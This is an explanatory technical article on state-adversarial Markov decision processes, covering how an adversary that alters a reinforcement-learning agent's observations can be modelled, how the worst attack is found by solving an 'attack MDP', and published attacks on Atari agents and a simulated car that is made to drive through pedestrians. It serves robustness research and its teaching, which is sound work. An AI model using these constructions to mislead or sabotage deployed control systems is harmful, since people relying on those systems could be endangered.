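# State-adversarial Markov decision processes: optimal attacks on an agent's observations and bounds on the damage

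## Markov decision processes and attacks on what an agent observes

A state-adversarial Markov decision process is a model of an agent that acts on corrupted observations. An adversary changes what the agent sees, within set limits, but does not change the environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It extends the ordinary Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s and describes a sequence of decisions made under uncertainty.

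### States, actions, rewards and value

A Markov decision process has five parts: a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ and the agent receives the reward $R(s,a,s')$. A reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The sets $S$ and $A$ are finite unless stated otherwise.

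A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting, with $\pi(a \mid s)$ the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. The value of a policy is the discounted reward it earns on average from a given starting state:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value cannot exceed $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call this number the effective horizon, since it gives the rough number of steps over which future rewards still matter: 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$, and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

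A small example from Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, makes this concrete. There are three states: a start $s_0$, a good state $g$ and a bad state $b$. Leaving $g$ pays 1 and every other move pays 0. From $g$ and from $b$ the agent returns to $s_0$ whatever it does, so its only real choice is at $s_0$. Suppose that action $a_1$ leads from there to $g$ with probability 0.9 and to $b$ with probability 0.1, and that $a_2$ has the odds the other way round. If the agent reaches $g$ with probability $q$ each time it leaves $s_0$, then

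$$V(s_0) = \frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that always takes $a_1$ at the start gets a value of 4.26. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 gives 2.37, and always taking $a_2$ gives 0.47.

### The Bellman equations

Nobody needs to add up infinitely many rewards to find a value. The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. For a fixed policy this is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

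$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_\pi(s')\big].$$

The inner sum, for a single action, is the action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$, the expected return if the agent takes $a$ once and follows $\pi$ from then on. Each state gives one linear equation, and standard linear algebra solves them together. In the example, always taking $a_1$ gives $V(g) = 1 + 0.9\,V(s_0)$, $V(b) = 0.9\,V(s_0)$ and $V(s_0) = 0.9\,[0.9\,V(g) + 0.1\,V(b)]$, so $V(g) \approx 4.84$, $V(b) \approx 3.84$ and $V(s_0) \approx 4.26$.

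To get the best achievable value $V^*$, one replaces the policy's average over actions by a maximum:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big].$$

The maximum makes the equation nonlinear, so the usual way to solve it is by iteration. The method starts with any guess for $V^*$ and repeatedly puts the current guess into the right-hand side to get the next one. With an initial guess of zero for every state, the successive estimates of $V^*(s_0)$ in the example are 0, 0.81, 0.81, 1.47, 1.47 and 2.00, and they keep rising towards 4.26.

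This works because each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. Let $D$ be the largest gap between two guesses $U$ and $W$ in any state. For any one action, the rewards on the right-hand side are the same under both guesses and cancel, leaving $\gamma$ times an average of the gaps between $U$ and $W$, which is at most $\gamma D$. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap, because the maxima of two lists differ by at most the largest difference between corresponding entries. One round therefore turns a gap of $D$ into a gap of at most $\gamma D$. An operation with this property is called a contraction.

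Now let $W = V^*$, which the operation leaves unchanged. After $k$ rounds the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error. The same argument shows that the solution is unique, since two solutions at distance $D$ would need $D \le \gamma D$, hence $D = 0$. In the example the initial error is 4.84, and 59 rounds guarantee an error below 0.01. As Chen and colleagues point out, the number of rounds grows with the effective horizon and with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, but not with the number of states. The argument also holds for a fixed policy, where there is no maximum, and for a minimum, which is what an adversary seeks.

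Grand-Clément also proves that, in the finite case, a single deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal from every starting state. In each state, this policy picks an action that attains the maximum in the equation for $V^*$, and its value is exactly $V^*$. Randomising cannot improve on it, since an average of several numbers is never larger than the largest of them. Memory does not help either. If a rival policy uses its whole history to choose one action and then receives $V^*$ of the state it reaches as a final reward, its expected return is at most $V^*$ of the state it left. The same bound holds if the rival takes more steps before receiving the final reward. As the number of steps grows, discounting makes that reward negligible, so the rival's true value is also at most $V^*$. The proof assumes that the agent sees the state it is in.

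### When the observation is wrong

A partially observable Markov decision process is a standard model for an agent that does not see the state. The agent receives only an observation, whose probabilities depend on the state in a fixed way. From its past observations and actions, it can compute a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this model as the general framework for its survey.

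Under an observation attack, observations no longer depend on the state in a fixed way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. If the coordinates are slightly off, a route that would be safe from the reported position can run the car into a wall. Fixed observation probabilities describe ordinary sensor noise well enough, but an adversary picks the error in each state that does the most harm to the policy in use, and would pick different errors against a different policy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that partial observability does not capture this worst case.

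The victim is the agent under attack. At each step, the adversary shows the victim an observation $\hat{s}$ in place of the true state $s$. The victim draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})$, but the transition probabilities and reward are the ordinary ones for taking that action in $s$. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) conclude in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* that any loss must come from the victim choosing a poor action, because the adversary changes only the observation.

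In the three-state example, two policies that are equally good on true observations can lose very different amounts under attack. Suppose the victim takes $a_1$ in $s_0$ and $a_2$ in the other two states. This policy is optimal, with a value of 4.26, because the choice of action in those two states makes no difference. An adversary that shows $g$ whenever the true state is $s_0$ makes the victim take $a_2$ in the only state where the choice matters, and the value falls to 0.47, a loss of 89 percent. A victim that takes $a_1$ in all three states has the same value without an attack, but loses nothing under this attack or any other.

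### The first attacks, and the usual limit on them

Researchers began to publish such attacks in 2017, against neural networks that play Atari video games from the screen image. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, considered an attacker who could alter the pixels of Pong, but not the score, while the network was still learning. A month later Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked fully trained agents on four games. They used the network's gradient to find whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would make the agent's preferred action less likely, then changed every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 was in many cases enough to cut the agent's score by half or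 more. A change that small disappears when the image is rounded to ordinary 8-bit colour. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found that gradient perturbations were at least ten times as effective as random noise on Pong.

The limit in that attack, at most $\varepsilon$ for each pixel, has become the usual one. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a list of numbers is its largest entry in absolute value, and the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a state $s$ contains every observation that differs from $s$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate:

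$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \max_i |\hat{s}_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The radius $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1/255 on Atari images, which is one step on the 256-level brightness scale.

Even a budget that small can have a large effect, because it applies to each coordinate separately and an image has many coordinates. Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a linear score $w \cdot x$. The perturbation that raises the score most moves each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Their agents read four images of 84 by 84 pixels at a time, or 28,224 numbers. Moving each number by 1/255 in this way would shift a linear score by about 111 times the average absolute weight. Over short distances, neural networks are often close enough to linear for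 the method to work.

Budgets are hard to compare across tasks because $\varepsilon$ is in the observation's units. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the change to raw sensor values, with budgets from 0.003 in a driving simulator to 0.20 in some simulated robot tasks. Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change over all pixels (the $\ell_1$ norm), which lets the adversary change a few pixels a lot. In Pong, the best attack under this limit drew a fake ball below the real one.

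These early attacks showed that an adversary can do damage, but they did not look for the most damaging attack. The method of Huang and colleagues perturbs each image separately to turn the agent away from its preferred action, but changing the action may reduce the reward greatly or not at all. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Pong, where a wrong move is harmless while the ball is far away but loses the point when the ball is close. Its attack selected which steps to perturb, and on five Atari games it removed as much reward as an attack on every step while intervening about a quarter as often. A wrong action also changes which states come next. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that perturbations therefore compound over time, which they do not do for an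 image classifier.

### How far an attack moves the victim's actions

Since the adversary reaches the world only through the victim's actions, a natural way to size up an attack is to compare $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$, the action probabilities the victim would have used, with $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})$, the ones it does use. The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is half the sum of the absolute differences:

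$$D_{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. If the victim chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 on the true state, and with 0.6 and 0.4 on the false observation, the distance is 0.3. For a deterministic policy, the distance is 0 if the false observation leaves the action unchanged and 1 if it changes the action.

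Total variation is awkward to compute for many continuous distributions, such as those over the motor commands of a robot. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is often easier:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

For two normal distributions, for instance, it has a simple formula in terms of their means and covariances. It is not a true distance, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result, from 0.226 to 0.311 in the two-action example. It is infinite when an action has positive probability under $P$ but zero probability under $Q$.

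Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

$$D_{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}.$$

In the example the right-hand side is 0.336, slightly above the true distance of 0.3. The inequality guarantees that the total variation distance is small whenever the KL divergence is small. The converse is false. Once the divergence exceeds 2, the inequality gives no information, because its right-hand side is then larger than 1, the maximum total variation distance.

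None of this shows yet how much reward an agent loses when its action probabilities shift. A shift of 0.3 may be harmless in one state and very damaging in another, and the adversary can choose a new perturbation at every step. Given a policy and a limit on the perturbations, what is the worst attack, and how much can it reduce the agent's reward?

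## The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Answering that question takes an exact statement of what the adversary may do. Zhang and colleagues provide one by adding a single ingredient to the ordinary Markov decision process. Each state $s$ gets a perturbation set $B(s)$, which contains the observations the adversary may show when the true state is $s$. A state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP, is the tuple

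$$(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma),$$

whose other five parts are the same as before. The adversary is a function $\nu$ from states to states, with $\nu(s) \in B(s)$ for every $s$.

A false observation is always a member of $S$, so the victim's policy has a response to anything it might see. For example, the adversary can report the wrong location to a car, but it has to report some location. In practice $B(s)$ also contains $s$, which lets the adversary leave an observation unchanged. The victim's value under the worst attack is therefore never higher than its natural value, meaning its value without an attack. If $B(s)$ contains only $s$, the adversary has no choice and the model is an ordinary Markov decision process. In the three-state example, an adversary that may show any state at any time has three options in each of three states, so there are 27 possible adversaries.

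### One step, in order

Each time step runs as follows:

1. The environment is in the true state $s_t$.
2. The adversary sees $s_t$ and shows the victim $\hat{s}_t = \nu(s_t)$, a member of $B(s_t)$.
3. The victim sees only $\hat{s}_t$ and draws an action $a_t$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t)$.
4. The environment draws the next state $s_{t+1}$ from $p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$ and pays the reward $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$.

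The false observation does not appear in step 4, and at the next step the adversary can choose any observation in $B(s_{t+1})$, whatever it chose before. A perturbation budget therefore applies to each step separately.

In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) divide a step in much the same way and point out that an attacker could interfere at every stage, by changing the state, the observation, the action before it reaches the environment, or the reward before it reaches the agent. In an SA-MDP, the attacker can change only the observation.

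### Assumptions about the adversary

Zhang and colleagues assume that $\nu$ is deterministic, does not change over time, and depends only on the current state. Many early attacks fit this description. They compute each perturbation from the current image and a network with fixed weights, so the same image always gets the same perturbation.

These restrictions do not reduce the maximum damage the adversary can do. When the victim's policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, as the next section proves, and every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

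The argument requires the victim to be memoryless too. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, note that a victim with memory could detect and exploit patterns in the sequence of observations, forcing the adversary to adapt.

A more substantial assumption is that the adversary knows the true state. The function $\nu$ takes this state as input, whereas the victim sees only $\hat{s}$, and Venkatesh and colleagues list this imbalance among the properties of the model that matter most for a defence. A real attacker with a poor view of the true state might do much less harm. The assumption is cautious, though, because the victim's value under the best fully informed adversary is a lower bound on its value under any less informed adversary restricted to the same perturbation sets.

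### Merging the victim and the adversary

For a fixed victim $\pi$ and a fixed adversary $\nu$, the value under attack satisfies

$$V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s')\big].$$

The only difference from the ordinary Bellman equation is that $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$ has replaced $\pi(a \mid s)$. The transition probabilities and rewards still contain the true state. Now define a merged policy by

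$$(\pi\circ\nu)(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid \nu(s)).$$

With this definition, the equation is the ordinary Bellman equation for the policy $\pi\circ\nu$. A victim under attack earns what an agent with accurate observations would earn if it followed $\pi\circ\nu$. The previous section's results on evaluating a fixed policy therefore apply here, including the uniqueness of the solution and the convergence of the iteration.

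Suppose a victim in the three-state example takes $a_1$ with probability 0.9 when it sees $s_0$, 0.6 when it sees $g$ and 0.3 when it sees $b$. Its natural value from $s_0$ is 3.88. If the adversary shows $g$ whenever the true state is $s_0$, the merged policy takes $a_1$ in $s_0$ with probability 0.6. The chance of reaching the good state is then $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$, and the value is $0.9 \times 0.58/(1 - 0.81) = 2.75$. Showing $b$ instead lowers the value to 1.61.

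The merging also works for an adversary that picks its observations at random. If it shows $\hat{s}$ with probability $\nu(\hat{s} \mid s)$, the merged policy is an average, as Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it:

$$(\pi\circ\nu)(a \mid s) = \sum_{\hat{s}} \nu(\hat{s} \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid \hat{s}).$$

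An adversary that shows $s_0$ half the time and $g$ the other half makes the victim take $a_1$ with probability 0.75, which gives a value of 3.32. That is halfway between the values for always showing $s_0$ and always showing $g$, so this adversary would do better to show $g$ every time.

### The action distributions an adversary can reach

The value under attack depends on $\nu$ only through the merged policy. In a true state $s$, then, the adversary's choice of an observation amounts to a choice of one action distribution from the set

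$$\{\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}) : \hat{s} \in B(s)\}.$$

In $s$, the adversary can only choose an element of this set. Two false images that produce the same action probabilities therefore have the same effect, however different they look. The adversary's choice in one state does not limit its choice in another.

In the example, if the adversary may show any state, the set for $s_0$ contains three distributions, in which $a_1$ has probability 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3. No attack can push the probability of $a_1$ below 0.3, because the victim never goes lower on any observation. The value cannot fall below 1.61, even though an agent that always takes $a_2$ would get only 0.47. For a victim that always takes its highest-scoring action, the set consists of the actions that score highest for at least one observation in $B(s)$. If the set contains only one action, the adversary cannot change the victim's action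 in that state.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this view of an attack as a change of policy. One advantage is that an action distribution is much smaller than an observation. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so the distribution is a list of at most 18 numbers, while the observation is an image with thousands of pixels. The view also separates two questions that the raw perturbation combines. The victim's policy and the perturbation sets determine which distributions the adversary can reach, and the environment determines how much reward the victim loses under each one.

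The set is connected, meaning that it has no gaps, when the policy varies continuously with the observation and $B(s)$ is a norm ball. With two actions, for example, an adversary that can make the probability of $a_1$ either 0.9 or 0.6 can also produce every value in between. When the action distribution in a single state changes along a straight line, the value of the policy rises throughout, falls throughout, or stays constant. So if a small shift away from the victim's normal behaviour lowers the value, a larger shift in the same direction lowers it at least as much. Sun and colleagues conclude that an adversary should push as far as its budget allows in whichever direction it picks. They leave open at this stage which direction is best, which depends on the rewards and transitions.

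### How the model differs from its neighbours

Several older models also describe an agent in an unreliable or hostile world, but in the three-state example they give different values to the same policy. The table below compares the two victims from the previous section, which both have a natural value of 4.26. One takes $a_1$ in $s_0$ and $a_2$ in the other two states, and the other takes $a_1$ everywhere. Each row gives their values from $s_0$ under the worst disturbance that the model allows.

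| Model | Disturbance | $a_1$ in $s_0$ only | $a_1$ everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MDP | An adversary may show any state | 0.47 | 4.26 |
| Robust Markov decision process | The chance that $a_1$ leads to $g$ may drop from 0.9 to 0.8 | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| Partially observable process | In $s_0$, the sensor shows $g$ one time in ten | 3.88 | 4.26 |
| Two-player Markov game | An opponent may move the agent from $g$ to $b$ | 0 | 0 |
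| Action perturbation | An adversary picks the action one time in ten | 3.88 | 3.88 |

In a robust Markov decision process the agent sees the true state, but the transition probabilities may take the worst values within a given range. This suits uncertainty about the physical world, such as when a robot is heavier than the simulated one used in training. Ignoring the observation doesn't protect the agent, because the same action has worse consequences under the changed transition probabilities. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, warn that some papers use "robust reinforcement learning" for this problem of uncertain transitions rather than for attacks on observations.

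The noise in a partially observable process isn't chosen to harm the agent, so the sensor in the table errs at the same rate whatever the agent's policy. But Zhang and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper that if the adversary in an SA-MDP is fixed and the victim is free to choose its policy, the victim faces exactly a partially observable process, with $\nu(\hat{s} \mid s)$ as the observation probabilities. An SA-MDP is difficult because the victim must prepare for every such process the perturbation sets allow, and the worst of them depends on the policy it chooses.

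In a two-player Markov game, both players see the true state and can change it. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, for example, an agent trains against a second learner that acts directly on the environment, such as by pushing a simulated robot off balance. If the opponent's behaviour is fixed, it becomes part of the environment, and the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Fixing the adversary's behaviour in an SA-MDP instead gives the agent a harder, partially observable problem, because it still cannot see the true state.

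Action perturbation changes the victim's action after the victim has chosen it. In an example from the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a car chooses a steering angle $\alpha$ and the wheels turn by $\alpha + \varepsilon$. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) limits the perturbation with an $\ell_\infty$ bound, as is usual for observation perturbations. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) also studies an adversary that takes over with a fixed probability and performs the worst possible action, as in the last row of the table.

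Sun and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that attacks on observations and attacks on actions both amount to replacing the victim's policy with another one, but the available replacements differ. An adversary that seizes control one time in ten can introduce an action the victim would never take. An adversary that changes observations can only choose among the victim's own responses to the states in $B(s)$, so its power depends on how much the policy varies within that set. Always taking $a_1$ is therefore a complete defence against attacks on observations but not against attacks on actions.

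### What the perturbation set stands for

The definition allows $B(s)$ to be any set of states, and the set can differ from state to state. In a small example from Kaplowitz and colleagues, the adversary can make either of two states look like the other but cannot disguise a third. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues let the adversary report a neighbouring cell on a grid.

In many applications, the adversary can represent sensor error instead of an attacker. If a position sensor is accurate to within five metres, $B(s)$ can be the set of all positions within five metres of $s$, and the adversary represents the worst pattern of errors the sensor could produce. The resulting value is a lower bound that holds for any errors within the stated accuracy. It will often be pessimistic, since real errors are not chosen to do the most harm.

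The usual choice is still the $\ell_\infty$ ball. A simulated robot's state lists quantities in different units, such as joint angles and velocities, so Zhang and colleagues normalise the states before applying the ball. One budget then makes sense for all the coordinates. Their 2020 experiments used a budget of 0.075 for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d. The ball still bounds each coordinate separately, so it can contain combinations of readings that a real robot would never produce.

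For images, the ball is meant to contain the changes an attacker could make unnoticed. A budget of 1/255 per pixel does keep changes invisible, but the ball leaves out many false images that would look normal. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a driving simulator, in an example where a car approaches a crossing with pedestrians on it. Noise with a budget of 15/255 is plainly visible in the camera image, yet the pedestrians are all still there.

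Their own attack, SHIFT, generates false images with a diffusion model instead of keeping them within a norm ball. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an image in many small steps, and SHIFT steers this process towards images on which the victim chooses a bad action. Both versions of the attack make the victim drive on when there are pedestrians at the crossing. One starts from the true recent history and removes the pedestrians. The other continues from the false images the victim has already seen and builds up an imaginary drive in which the car is already past the crossing.

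A limit on how much each pixel can change rules out removing a pedestrian, because that changes a small part of the image by a large amount. Measures of overall similarity rank images very differently. On one such measure, where identical images score 1, images from the first version of SHIFT scored 0.999 in the Atari game Freeway, while images with ordinary attack noise at 15/255 scored between 0.59 and 0.75.

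The false images also did much more damage. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested them in Freeway on an agent that cleans up its observations with its own diffusion model. Under three standard noise attacks with a budget of 15/255, this agent scored about 29 points and changed its action in 3 to 10 percent of steps. The version of SHIFT that stays close to the true history cut the score to 21.8. The imaginary version cut it to 10.6 and changed the action in 51 percent of steps. A defence that works throughout a norm ball can therefore fail badly just outside it, on images that look more natural than many of those inside.

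The weakness is in the norm ball, since an SA-MDP could in principle use the set of all realistic images as its perturbation set. Sun, Liu and colleagues define an image as realistic if it is close to a state the agent could reach under some policy. They cannot practically check this directly, so they train a second network on ordinary images and treat an image as suspicious if the network reconstructs it poorly. This works well enough for generating attacks, but it does not give a set over which one could easily prove a worst case.

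In the imaginary drive, each false image also has to fit the ones before it, so the images available to the adversary depend on what it has already shown, whereas $B(s)$ depends only on the current state. To describe such an attack as an SA-MDP, one would have to include the recent observations in the state. Venkatesh and colleagues place diffusion attacks outside their threat model and require every attack they test to stay within the perturbation set.

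## Finding the worst attack on a fixed policy is itself a Markov decision process

To do the most damage, an adversary must account for the victim's future rewards as well as its immediate reward when choosing each observation, because the victim's action affects which state comes next, and some states are much worse for the victim than others.

Suppose that the victim is in a state $A$, that $\gamma = 0.9$, and that the adversary has three observations to choose from. If it shows $A$, the truth, the victim takes its usual action, earns 1 and stays in $A$. If it shows $X$, the victim earns 0 and stays in $A$. If it shows $Y$, the victim earns 0.9 but falls into a trap, where it receives −1 at every step for ever, whatever it sees. The victim's natural value is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. An adversary that minimises each reward separately shows $X$ every time, which brings the value down to 0. The optimal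 adversary shows $Y$ straight away. The victim collects almost its usual reward once, and then pays for it:

$$0.9 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -8.1.$$

The greedy adversary never finds this attack, because it looks only at the immediate reward, and 0 is lower than 0.9. Delaying the trap does less harm, since showing $X$ once and then $Y$ gives $0.9 \times (-8.1) = -7.29$. If $\gamma$ is below about 0.47, discounting shrinks the losses in the trap so much that showing $X$ forever is the better attack.

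### The attack MDP

A Markov decision process models choices that weigh an immediate payoff against the state they lead to. *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) put the adversary's problem in this form a year before Zhang and colleagues introduced the SA-MDP. To the adversary, a victim with a fixed policy behaves like part of the environment. The adversary shows an observation, the victim responds with known probabilities, and the state changes. The adversary's transition probabilities can therefore include the victim's policy.

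The result is the attack MDP, which has the same states and the same discount factor as the original process. In state $s$, the adversary's available actions are the observations in $B(s)$. If it shows $\hat{s}$, the world moves to $s'$ with probability

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\,p(s' \mid s,a),$$

and the adversary receives minus the reward that the victim earns on average:

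$$\hat{r}(s,\hat{s}) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s').$$

In both formulas, the victim's action depends on the false observation, and the result of that action depends on the true state.

The earlier example with the states $s_0$, $g$ and $b$ gives a small attack MDP. One of the victims in that example takes $a_1$ with probability 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on which of the three states it sees. In $s_0$, the adversary therefore has three actions, which lead to the good state with probabilities 0.82, 0.58 and 0.34. These probabilities already average over the victim's actions, so those actions don't appear in the attack MDP.

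The construction works because the victim's policy is fixed and memoryless, so $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{r}$ depend only on the current state and the observation the adversary shows. If the victim were still learning, the same observation in the same state could have different effects at different times, and the process would not be Markov in $s$ alone.

### The published reward and the penalty for breaking the rules

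Zhang and colleagues define the same process in their 2020 paper in a slightly more complicated way. Their reward also depends on the next state:

$$\hat{R}(s,\hat{s},s') = -\frac{\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s')}{\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\,p(s' \mid s,a)}.$$

The fraction is the victim's average reward, given that the adversary showed $\hat{s}$ in state $s$ and the next state was $s'$. The victim might have taken any of several actions to reach $s'$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it took $a$ is $\pi(a \mid \hat{s})\,p(s' \mid s,a)$ divided by the total probability of reaching $s'$. The formula uses these probabilities as weights to average the victim's reward, then changes the sign.

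For example, suppose that on seeing $\hat{s}$ the victim goes left with probability 0.75 and right with probability 0.25. Going left reaches $s'$ with probability 0.2 and gives a reward of 1 on arrival, and going right reaches it with probability 0.6 and gives a reward of 5. Each action contributes 0.15 to the probability of reaching $s'$, so a victim that arrives there is equally likely to have gone left or right, even though it chooses left three times as often. Its average reward on reaching $s'$ is 3, so the adversary's reward is −3.

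Averaging $\hat{R}$ over the next state gives $\hat{r}$, because each term is weighted by $\hat{p}(s' \mid s,\hat{s})$, which cancels the denominator of $\hat{R}(s,\hat{s},s')$. Grand-Clément proves that replacing the rewards in any ordinary Markov decision process with their expectation over next states doesn't change the problem, since the Bellman equations contain only that expectation. We can therefore use the simpler reward $\hat{r}$ in place of $\hat{R}$.

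The other complication concerns the perturbation set. Zhang and colleagues let the adversary show any state in $S$, but give it a penalty $C$ in place of its usual reward whenever it shows one outside $B(s)$. The penalty has to be so severe that breaking the rule never pays. Let $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest rewards the victim can receive. An adversary that breaks the rule gets $C$ now and at most $-R_{\min}$ at every later step, so its total is at most $C - \gamma R_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. An adversary that keeps to the rule gets at least $-R_{\max}$ at every step, or $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Breaking the rule is certain to be worse if

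$$C < \frac{\gamma R_{\min} - R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, $C$ must be below −10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and below −100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Zhang and colleagues also require $C < -R_{\max}$, but this follows from the condition above.

The penalty must outweigh everything the adversary could gain later by breaking the rule, not just any single reward. Suppose that $Y$, the observation that leads to the trap, lies outside $B(A)$, and that $C = -5$. If the adversary showed $Y$, it would receive −5 once and then 1 at every later step, for a total of $-5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 4$. The best permitted attack, showing $X$ forever, gives it 0. The adversary would therefore choose $Y$, and the solution of the attack MDP would not be a valid attack. In this example $C$ has to be below −9. The general formula gives −19 because it allows for the worst possible combination of rewards.

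None of this is necessary if the adversary's actions in $s$ are the members of $B(s)$, as Russo and Proutiere define them. A Markov decision process can have different actions in different states, and the standard theorems still apply. The restricted version also has fewer actions to search.

### Why solving the attack MDP gives the worst attack

It remains to show that an optimal policy in the attack MDP really is an optimal adversary. Take any adversary $\nu$ that stays within the perturbation sets, and let $\hat{V}_\nu$ be its value in the attack MDP. This value satisfies the Bellman equation

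$$\hat{V}_\nu(s) = \hat{r}(s,\nu(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{p}(s' \mid s,\nu(s))\,\hat{V}_\nu(s').$$

Inserting the definitions of $\hat{r}$ and $\hat{p}$ and multiplying both sides by −1 gives

$$-\hat{V}_\nu(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,(-\hat{V}_\nu(s'))\big].$$

This is the equation for the victim's value under attack, $V_{\pi\circ\nu}$, with $-\hat{V}_\nu$ in its place. The equation has only one solution, so $\hat{V}_\nu = -V_{\pi\circ\nu}$ in every state. An adversary that maximises its own value therefore minimises the victim's.

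The same relation holds for adversaries that act at random or remember the past. Any such adversary produces each sequence of true states and false observations with the same probability in both processes, and the expected rewards at each step differ only in sign.

Section 1's theorem for ordinary Markov decision processes therefore applies to attacks too, so an optimal adversary always exists when there are finitely many states. Sun and colleagues (2021) prove the same result with a closely related construction, which they call a policy perturbation MDP. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) extends the result to several victims by treating their adversaries as one joint adversary that picks an observation for each victim.

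A single adversary is also the worst one from every starting state. Once the victim is in a given state, the most harmful attack from then on does not depend on how the victim got there, so the adversary can use the same false observation in that state wherever the victim started. It therefore never has to give up damage from one starting state to do more from another, and it need not know where the victim will begin.

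Randomness and memory do not make the adversary stronger, because they bring no advantage in any finite Markov decision process. The restrictions that Zhang and colleagues place on the adversary therefore do not weaken it against a fixed, memoryless victim.

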